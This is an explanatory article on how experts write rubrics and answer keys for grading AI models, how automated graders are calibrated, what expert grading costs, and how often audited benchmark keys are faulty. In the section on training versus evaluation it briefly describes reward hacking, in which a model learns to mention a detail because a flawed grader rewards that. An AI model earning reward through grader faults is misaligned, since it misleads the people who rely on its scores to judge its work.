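# Expert grading in AI training: who writes the answer keys, who checks the graders, and whether models can take over

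## What do expert graders do when an AI model is trained?

In expert grading, people with professional knowledge of a field, such as physicians, lawyers, accountants or scientists, decide what counts as good work from an AI model. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on expert grading both to improve their models and to measure their performance. Experts rarely read every answer a model produces. Software does most of the marking, while experts write the standard it applies and compare its marks with their own. This software is often an *automated grader*, a language model that scores another model's work. Research papers also call it an "LLM judge", "autograder" or "verifier".

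Much of the expert work passes through labour brokers. The Turkish news site bianet reports that firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier hire coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for clients that include OpenAI and Meta. The contractors write difficult prompts, judge a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. These tasks serve different purposes in training, and a model that can do one of them may be no help with another.

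### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Pretraining needs no grader, because the text itself contains the correct next token.

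The next step is fine-tuning on example answers. People or stronger models write prompts and good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Experts can write these responses. This method teaches the model what a good answer looks like but doesn't correct its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning supplies that correction. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The number that drives the adjustment is the *reward*. DeepSeek trains a set of specialist models this way, each for its own domain, and then distils them into the final model. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is also common in research on expert-based rewards. It converts the reward $r_i$ of attempt $i$ into an "advantage":

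$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all attempts at the same task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group count, so if every attempt earns the same reward, as often happens, the model learns nothing from that task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the example of eight attempts that each have a one-in-ten chance of success. Under pass-or-fail grading, 43 percent of such groups teach the model nothing, nearly always because every attempt fails.

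### Four sources of reward

The reward usually comes from one of four sources. An invented tax question shows how they differ. Suppose a country lets self-employed tenants deduct the rent for a room that they use only for work. A designer pays 12,000 a year in rent. From April to December she used one room, 15 percent of her flat, as a studio, but her brother slept there for two nights in August. How much may she deduct? A tax adviser might answer 1,350, which is 15 percent of nine months' rent, and add that the tax office could refuse the claim because of the brother's stay.

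Human preferences are the oldest of the four sources used to train chatbots. People compare two attempts and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which attempt people would favour. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method needs many comparisons and that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. On the tax question, a long, confident answer with the wrong figure could well get the higher score.

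A program can also check answers by running code against test cases or by comparing the final number with the correct answer, 1,350. This is cheap and consistent, which is why reinforcement learning advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. But a program that compares only the final number doesn't check the rest of the response.

Grading against a reference answer goes further than a program check. The adviser writes a complete worked answer, and an automated grader compares each attempt with it, allowing for different wording. In the simplest case, the comparison is a plain match, which is just a program check. But a reference answer gives only one line of reasoning to one conclusion. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, reports that on a benchmark of German case solutions, the automated grader disagreed with human graders most on presentation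 and on results that candidates had reached by different reasoning from the reference answer.

With a rubric, the adviser breaks the standard into criteria and gives each one points. For the tax question, she might award 4 points for the figure of 1,350, 3 for stating the work-only rule and 3 for warning about the brother's stay, and deduct 5 if the attempt tells the designer to conceal the stay. An automated grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) follows HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, in calculating the reward as the sum of the points earned divided by the total positive points, here 10. Four attempts at the tax question would score as follows.

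| Attempt | Number check | Rubric points | Rubric reward | Advantage under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350; states the rule; warns about the stay | 1 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 1,350; states the rule; no warning | 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.7 | +0.47 |
| 1,800 (counts twelve months); states the rule; no warning | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.78 |
| 1,350; states the rule; advises her to hide the stay | 1 | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 0.2 | −1.09 |

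Under the number check, training would push the model towards the advice to hide the stay as strongly as towards the complete answer. Under the rubric, training would push the model away from that advice and favour the complete answer over one that is merely correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) stresses another advantage of rubrics, which is that a developer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion, whereas a reward model trained on preferences returns only a number.

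Reference answers and rubrics have spread to law, medicine, finance and research because work in those fields is more like the tax question than a sum. An answer can contain the right result and still be dangerous, quality comes in degrees, and often more than one conclusion is defensible. Programs that measure word overlap with a reference text grade such work poorly. Nagl reports that on legal summaries, experts' scores correlated with one standard overlap measure at only .13 to .21. Preference comparisons would need the same scarce experts repeatedly.

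Expert rubrics began as a way to test models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. A benchmark named PRBench did something similar for law and finance. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses 65 questions about AI science, for which experienced researchers designed 931 criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, the broad move from using rubrics as tests to using them as rewards in training came in 2025 and 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek still uses programs to check tasks that are easy to verify, but for the rest it replaces the conventional reward model with rubrics, and the model being trained also acts as the grader. DeepSeek reports needing only a "minimal" set of human annotations but doesn't say how many.

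Gunjal and colleagues directly compared several of these methods by training models on medical prompts and testing them on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. Models trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4 percent. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 23.9 percent when an automated grader rated their answers without expert material, 31.7 percent when the grader had a reference answer, and 34.8 percent when it had the physicians' rubric. The reference answer added 7.8 points, and replacing it with the rubric added another 3.1. This ordering is plausible, but the study used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, both to assign rewards and to score the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that particular grader.

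### Three human jobs

*Writing the answer key* comes before the model attempts the question. An answer key is a reference answer, a rubric or both. For the tax question, the adviser works out the 1,350, chooses the criteria and decides that advice to conceal should lose more points than the right figure earns. She does this once, and software can then apply her key to every attempt the model makes. The hard part is anticipating how an answer might go wrong, and how it might be right in a way she would not have chosen.

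*Grading work directly* means reading an attempt and giving a verdict on it. Suppose an attempt concludes that the designer may deduct nothing, because two nights of private use break the work-only rule, and argues the point well. Under the rubric, it doesn't get the 4 points for the figure. The adviser, reading the attempt, may decide that the conclusion is defensible and deserves full marks. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no legal study that had tested an automated grader on such alternative solutions.

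Direct verdicts have several uses. Experts' choices between attempts are used to train a reward model, their verdicts on a finished model's answers are used to measure how good it is, and verdicts that include reasons can help in writing a rubric.

In *grader calibration*, the developer checks the automated grader against an expert. The adviser marks, for example, forty attempts criterion by criterion, and the developer compares her marks with the automated grader's, usually using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The automated grader might give credit for the warning whenever an attempt mentions the brother, even if the attempt says his stay is harmless. The developer can then reword the criterion, add marked examples to the grader's instructions or switch to another model. None of these repairs is certain to work. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave an automated grader five marked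 examples for each judgment of university chemistry answers, its accuracy over 819 verdicts rose only from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, because 54 verdicts improved but 32 got worse.

The jobs are easy to lump together because the same few people can do all of them within a week. Bansal and colleagues at the asset manager Vanguard, for example, wanted to train a small model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts directly graded about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2, based on whether the documents each rewrite retrieved answered the question, and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria: whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, kept the names and numbers, was specific and was well formed. It then compared the automated grader's scores with held-out expert labels. After that, the experts' work was finished, and software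 graded eight attempts for each of about 79,000 training questions, more than 600,000 attempts in all.

That ratio makes the method look slightly better than it is. Part of the reward came from a program that checked whether the retrieved passages contained a known answer, so the project also relied on an answer key that other people had already written. Although finance motivates the paper, its questions came from a public collection on general subjects, so they could not reveal wrong judgments about regulation.

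### Grading for training and grading for evaluation

The tax adviser's rubric could be used in evaluation, where the grades add up to a score for a finished model without changing it, or in training, where the grades are used to change the model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers now use automated verdicts for both, which makes it tempting to apply findings about one to the other.

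An automated grader that is slightly too generous to every model does little harm in an evaluation, because the models' ranking stays the same. In training, the model learns from the grader's errors. If the grader credits every mention of the brother, the model will learn to mention the brother. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through faults in the grading. Cost also matters more in training, because a training run needs so many grades. Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, their main reference grader, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. They used Opus for evaluation but found it too expensive for training.

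Their experiments also show that the two uses are only loosely connected. They trained small models with different automated graders on medical, legal and financial rubrics, and measured each grader's agreement with three strong reference models by its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. On the hard HealthBench tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but Gemma produced one of the best trained models, while Qwen produced models that scored lower than they had before training. Agreement was therefore not enough to pick the best grader for training, though it was still somewhat useful, as the grader LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 and gave poor results.

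*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders that marked each criterion true or false with graders that scored it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of the two training graders, the scale made verdicts on medical answers less accurate, yet the models trained on it did better in seven of eight comparisons across medicine and science. The likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tied scores, and a finer scale produces fewer ties. Many of the differences were small, so the result is better evidence that grading accuracy isn't all that matters in training than that the scale is the better choice.

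Most published comparisons between automated graders and experts come from evaluation. Nagl's catalogue of graders for legal answers, for instance, covers student scripts and the outputs of finished models. Such studies can show that software may replace an expert in grading a fixed set of answers, but not that experts will see an improvement in a model trained on the software's marks, because training changes the answers being graded. The studies that do train models make little use of experts. Zhang and colleagues took their correct verdicts from a majority vote of three models, and Plesner and colleagues had two specialists in rubric data look over just 50 of the reference verdicts. In neither study did practising physicians or lawyers judge the trained models.

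Each of the three jobs needs its own evidence that models can do it. For answer keys, the test is to train one model on keys that experts wrote and another on keys that a model wrote, then have experts compare the results. For direct grading, the test is to have software and several experts grade the same attempts, preferably attempts by a model in the middle of training. Calibration is harder to hand over because it exists to find where the software departs from the experts, and a model doing it would need some other way of knowing what the experts would have said. All of this assumes that the experts can tell good work from bad. Where they cannot do so unaided, the problem belongs to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise such work anyway.

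## Why does expert grading not grow with computing power?

A developer that wants ten times as many attempts from a model can rent ten times as many chips. To get ten times as many answer keys, it has to find more experts, check their qualifications, teach them the format and wait while they work. The phrase "expert grading doesn't scale" means only that adding chips doesn't expand this human work. It doesn't rule out growth by other means, such as hiring, and developers have hired a great many experts since 2025.

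### Where the expert hours go

The cost of training a model against expert keys has three parts:

$$C = w\,T k + w\,V v + N c$$

$T$ is the number of tasks and $k$ the hours needed to write the key for one task. $V$ is the number of calibration verdicts, $v$ the hours for each, and $w$ an expert's hourly pay. $N$ is the number of attempts, and $c$ is the computing cost of producing and grading one attempt. Cheaper chips reduce $c$, and more chips let the model make more attempts in the same time. Neither directly changes the first two terms. Those terms also don't depend on $N$, so once a key exists, further attempts at the task require no expert time.

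Writing an answer key often takes more than one person. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that experts at the labour broker Mercor consult a team of others in their field before writing a rubric, so $k$ has to include everyone's hours.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 tax questions like the designer's. Each answer key takes advisers three hours. They also give 500 calibration verdicts, which take 15 minutes each. The table compares this plan with three others. In the last plan, advisers grade every attempt themselves, also at 15 minutes each, so calibration is unnecessary.

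| Plan | Attempts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1,000 attempts at each | 1 million | 3,125 |
| 1,000 questions, 10,000 attempts at each | 10 million | 3,125 |
| 10,000 questions, 1,000 attempts at each | 10 million | 30,125 |
| 1,000 questions, 1,000 attempts at each, all graded by advisers | 1 million | 253,000 |

The experts in the first plan would cost about $347,000 at $111 an hour, which is Mercor's average pay according to the Swedish news site Dagens PS. Grading the million attempts would cost $450 with the small grader that Plesner and colleagues priced, or about $133,000 with Claude Opus 4.6. Producing the attempts would cost more, and how much more depends on the model.

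Having the model attempt the same 1,000 questions more times takes no extra expert time, but it adds no new questions, and long training on a fixed set of answer keys causes other problems. Using the same computing power on 10,000 different questions takes nearly ten times as many expert hours.

Developers need new questions as a model improves, because a question that the model always answers correctly no longer teaches it anything. Writing new ones may also get harder. Dagens PS describes how Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the broker Surge AI, devises problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer one in half an hour. If his experience is typical, more computing power can increase $k$, because experts need longer to write questions that a stronger model can't answer.

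### Two thousand hours to grade one model

In evaluation, experts sometimes grade everything themselves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional work that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that an expert produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 percent of those who applied to write tasks. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

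To grade a model, OpenAI used a subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the relevant occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told which came from a person. The model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 expert hours.

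The true figure may well be higher. Experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, and at that pace the total would be about 3,600 hours. But the hours per model would be lower if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting. Patwardhan and colleagues evaluated seven models in this way. At an hour per comparison, that comes to nearly 14,000 hours, or almost seven years of full-time work. They list cost among the test's limitations and offer an automated grader as a cheaper proxy, but not a full substitute.

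Experts have to spend these grading hours again for each new model, although the human deliverables can be reused. By the experts' own estimates, a deliverable took 404 minutes on average to produce, or about 1,500 hours for all 220 tasks. (The paper also gives a mean of 9.5 hours per task, which would make the total about 2,100.) So grading a single model takes roughly as much expert time as producing all the human work it is compared with.

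### Why hiring more people doesn't remove the wait

Training needs far more grades than that. Grading a million attempts at an hour each would take a million expert hours, or about 480 years of full-time work for one person. Even a developer that could pay for this would face long delays, because reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each batch of attempts has to wait for the previous batch's grades. If a run had 1,000 rounds of 1,000 attempts, and 1,000 experts were available day and night to grade one attempt each per round, the run would still spend 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, waiting for grades. Hiring more experts would hardly help, because every attempt would already have its own grader.

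Answer keys avoid this particular wait, because experts write them before the run starts. But the run can't start until they have finished. If the human stage takes a fraction $f$ of a project's time and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, $S$ cannot exceed $1/f$, however large $s$ becomes. Take a ten-week project in which experts spend two weeks writing keys and checking the grader, and computing takes the other eight. If computing becomes ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is only 3.6 times faster. With infinitely fast chips, it would still take two weeks, which is five times faster. As computing speeds up, the experts' work takes a larger share of the project's time, rising from 20 percent to 71 percent in the tenfold case.

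The limit is strict only if one stage has to wait for the other. Experts can write the next set of answer keys while the model trains on the current one, and then the slower stage determines the overall speed. Calibration is harder to do in advance, because the experts need to see what the model being trained produces.

More experts also shorten the human stage, but only up to a point. A reviewer can't start until the writer has finished a draft, and in GDPval the writers revised their tasks between reviews. Spare hours in one profession also can't make up for a shortage in another. The 220 tasks include five from each occupation, so grading one model takes 45 comparisons per occupation. Five graders working ten hours a week could finish those in one to two weeks. If OpenAI could find only one suitable grader in some occupation, that grader would need between one and two months, which would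 delay the complete result.

Long tasks add to the delay. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The result for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, remained uncertain, with an upper bound 2.3 times the central estimate.

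METR doesn't blame the gap on a lack of experts, but its method shows why such measurements take so much human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is an average over successful attempts only, so someone who works on a task for two days and fails contributes nothing to it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed at most of it, and calls for still longer tasks. A developer can run a hundred copies of a model on a 20-hour task at once, but each human measurement takes a person 20 hours of work.

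### The market for expert graders in late 2026

Most publicly available numbers about this market come from the brokers, especially Mercor, founded in 2023, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody. Mercor says on its website that "the bottleneck isn't compute, it's human expertise", which is also its sales pitch. Its numbers deserve the same caution as those of any company seeking customers and investors.

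Dagens PS, drawing on Mercor's own pages and on an interview that Foody gave to the magazine Fast Company, reports the following rates.

| Work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 |
| Finance experts at Mercor | 60–180 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 |
| Average at Mercor | 111 |
| Average for all AI trainers | 31 |
| Simple tasks | 12–25 |

Foody put Mercor's average at about $125. The lower figures for the wider industry come from job-site data that Mercor compiled. Individual offers vary more widely than the averages do. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint mentions up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor.

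The number of experts depends on who is counted. Mercor claims more than five million in its network, while Foody told Fast Company that Mercor has over 100,000. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying around 30,000 experts by the hour in February. Hours are a better measure, and Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate. Mercor reports paying experts $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours a day, the work of some 6,300 full-time people.

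That is enough expert time to complete eighteen 2,000-hour GDPval evaluations in a day, or a million one-hour grades in four weeks. The million grades would cost about $111 million, which a large laboratory could afford occasionally. So the total number of hours is less of an obstacle than the delay between rounds of training and the need for the right specialists at the right moment.

Foody also told Fast Company that demand from the laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has a business interest in saying so, and he did not say at what price. If laboratories were willing to pay much more for the extra hours, pay would probably rise until more experts came forward or clients lost interest. Supply also depends on how strictly Mercor selects. According to bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, so most people who apply do not count towards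 its supply.

There are also experts with too little work. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose project tripled its workforce, after which other contractors claimed new tasks within seconds. Her billing fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. One anonymous contractor's account can't refute Foody's figure, but there can be a shortage of cardiologists and a surplus of communications specialists at the same time, and a single ratio of demand to supply would not show either.

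Many experts have few hours to spare, however well the work pays. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. A social worker in the same article earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours with real families. Higher pay could draw people like her away from their professions, but they would then stop gaining the experience that makes them useful as graders. Contractors also don't always use their own judgment in the hours they are paid for. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

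On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, as reported in CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody's announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026), says that revenue grew from an annual rate of $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months. He also put gross sales in the latest month at $250 million, which would come to $3 billion over twelve months. As the research firm Sacra explains, these sales figures count everything customers pay before Mercor pays its experts.

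PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on employee salaries. The ratio suggests that Mercor, which has only about 400 employees, uses AI heavily in its own operations, including to interview applicants. It doesn't show how much expert work software has replaced, because the experts are contractors and their pay isn't part of employee salaries.

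Other brokers have grown quickly too. micro1's gross annual revenue rate rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. Gold cites an estimate by an analyst at the data firm PitchBook that the whole market is worth at least $17 billion.

### How far the human stage can stretch

Mercor's growth is the plainest objection to the claim that expert grading doesn't scale. In October 2025, according to Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025), Mercor was paying its experts about $1.5 million a day. Within a year, it was paying $4 million a day. Few professional services expand that fast. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would turn 30,000 people into three million, and the number of qualified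 doctors or tax advisers must limit growth at some point.

Reusing experts' work probably matters more than recruiting more experts. Mercor (2025) describes the future of professional work as teaching an agent to do something once, "so the agent can do it a million times". Vanguard reused its rubric across a whole training run. One set of answer keys can also serve several developers. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 can sell some of its data to more than one customer, with gross margins of 80 to 90 percent on these ready-made products.

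Models also help experts write. In GDPval, OpenAI's models screened each submission for missing files and overly simple tasks, and the experts decided whether to follow the advice. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026) describes a data company in which experts devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality checking. Computing power can therefore reduce $k$ indirectly. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all data of value to laboratories will have some human input for the foreseeable future and will also need automated methods. His company sells that combination, and the Reuters report doesn't say how many expert hours it saves.

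By a rough calculation, thin test coverage of most office work looks affordable. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, and finds that only 924 of those tasks have at least five test questions. Mercor calls the result provisional, and it is bound to understate coverage because the list of benchmarks is incomplete. If the count is right, bringing every remaining task up to five would take almost 90,000 new questions. If each took as long to write as a GDPval deliverable takes to produce, the work would need about 600,000 expert hours, which is less than three weeks of what Mercor pays for now. Reviews would add to that, and many of the tasks are physical and don't suit a written test.

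A set of answer keys loses its training value once the model masters the tasks, and stronger models need tasks that are longer, as at METR, or harder to devise, as for Grechuk. A developer can pay for more expert work and use each key for any number of attempts, but buying more chips doesn't by itself increase the supply of new keys. If each generation of models raises the expert hours needed per key faster than AI assistance lowers them, expert time will take up a growing share of the work, even while brokers keep hiring. That share will shrink if AI assistance lowers the hours faster.

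## How is an answer key written, and how often is it wrong?

Answer keys made of rubrics usually follow the model of HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Its 262 physicians, from 60 countries, wrote a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Teams in law, finance and Chinese medicine have since copied much of the design, and some describe the process of writing criteria in more detail.

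### From a task to a key

Writing an answer key begins with choosing a task. For *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals for questions that they or their clients would want answered. They discouraged exam-style questions, and the experts kept to topics they knew. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 2,500 Chinese medical cases, either from experience or by adapting anonymised real cases. Zheng, Li and colleagues say that most of HealthBench's conversations came from models instead.

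Developers usually want tasks that current models fail. Zheng and colleagues had experts grade answers from three leading models and dropped every case with a combined score above 50 percent. This keeps a test hard, but it also raises the share of wrong keys, because models are marked as failing whenever the key is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 keys are wrong, and models fail all of those tasks and 20 percent of the rest. Keeping only the failures leaves 240 tasks, and 50 of them, or 21 percent, have wrong keys. Zheng and colleagues had senior clinicians audit only about a fifth of the cases that survived the filter.

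The expert then works out a reference answer, such as the 1,350 in the tax example and the reasoning behind it, and splits it into criteria. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be correct, test one thing, be clearly true or false of a response, and contain everything needed to judge it. The criteria could not overlap, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect answer.

These rules follow from how the software works. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a page in an open-source library of AI tests, the automated grader receives the conversation and one criterion at a time. A good criterion therefore includes the answer, as in "States that the designer may deduct 1,350", because a grader given only "Gives the correct deduction" would have to calculate the figure itself. A good criterion also describes something anyone can look for, such as a warning that the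 tax office might refuse the claim, while "Handles the brother's stay well" asks for an opinion. The figure and the warning need separate criteria, because a criterion that asks for both doesn't specify how to grade an attempt that contains only one.

Keeping criteria independent is the hardest rule to follow. If the adviser adds a 2-point criterion for counting nine months, an attempt whose only mistake is using twelve loses those 2 points and also the 4 for the final figure. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids penalizing the same error twice. The adviser could instead award the 4 points for taking 15 percent of whatever rent the attempt used. That is fairer, but the automated grader then has to follow the attempt's reasoning instead of looking for a number.

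### From points to a score

Next, the expert gives each criterion a weight. Akyürek and colleagues had their experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number between −10 and 10. They say this made the weights more consistent. HealthBench also uses positive and negative points, and its score is the points earned as a share of the total positive points, as in the tax rubric.

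Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A response that does everything right scores 22/22, or 1. One that ignores her fear and invents a clinical detail, but otherwise does everything right, scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 0.36. A single response can score below zero, but the average over all conversations is limited to between 0 and 1.

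Under this method, good points can make up for a serious error. A response to the diabetic woman that did everything else right but invented a clinical detail would still score 0.64. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a procurement appeals board. An automated grader, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rule that certain errors fail the whole answer might have prevented this, though Nagl notes that nobody tested one.

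High scores can also mean something other than good practice, because a model trained on a rubric learns to cover everything the rubric lists. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases and had a separate group grade the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of 30 criteria. Physicians working without AI also scored low on HealthBench, at 0.13. A rubric lists everything a careful author could want, while a busy doctor writes a short answer, so these scores don't mean that the doctors were wrong two-thirds of the time or more.

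### Review, revision and hours

A second expert normally reviews the draft. In PRBench, this reviewer edited the key and sent comments back to the author, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules. Another expert then marked each criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on 93.9 percent of the criteria. A typical task has 16 or 17 criteria, so if disputes fell at random, nearly two-thirds of tasks would contain at least one disputed criterion. Disputes probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would lower that share.

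Zheng and colleagues report that each case and its key took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review. In the two workstreams that produced most of the cases, a faulty case could go back to its author up to three times before the team discarded it. At a minimum of 10 hours per case, the whole set would have taken at least 34,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan, which comes to less than 50 yuan an hour, or about seven dollars. Either the doctors were paid very little or one of the estimates is far off.

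The figures for other projects are very different. Nagl cites about three expert hours per item for a Chinese legal test. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. One person wrote each key, a second revised it with the first, and a third made the final changes. These people, whom Sharma and colleagues call experts, were skilled question writers with a scientific or technical background rather than specialists in each subject.

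Rubrics are still revised after grading starts, because a faulty criterion often shows up only when someone gives an answer that the rubric's author didn't expect. Nagl recommends issuing a new version of the rubric and regrading every script marked under the old one. A developer can do that after an evaluation, but in training the old grades have already changed the model, so the only full remedy is to retrain from an earlier copy.

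### What audits of published keys have found

The best evidence on error rates comes from mathematics and programming, where errors are easiest to prove. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flagged problems before any corrections were released. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly stated questions.

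The time it takes to solve these problems helps explain why so many errors got past expert vetting. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who doesn't solve the problem independently can check only that the author's solution looks plausible.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a bug in real software. The answer key is a set of tests written by the software's developers, which a program runs on the model's fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious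 faults in the tests or task description for 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests rejected working solutions over details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that repaired three faults.

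OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

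| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks with faults | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 (42%) | Epoch AI, after AI-assisted and human review |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 (59.4%) | Six or more engineers per task, plus a second team |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 by filter, then 286 by AI agents | 200 (27.4% of 731) | One researcher, from the agents' summaries |
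| SWE-bench Pro | The same 286 by engineers | 249 (34.1% of 731) | Five engineers per task |

The 59.4 percent covers only the tasks OpenAI picked as most likely to be faulty, not all of SWE-bench Verified. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 16 percent. That figure and the ones for SWE-bench Pro are probably too low, since nobody rechecked the tasks that o3 solved or that the filter passed. But OpenAI doesn't mention mixing sound tasks in with the 286, so the engineers may have expected to find faults, which could have led them to report too many.

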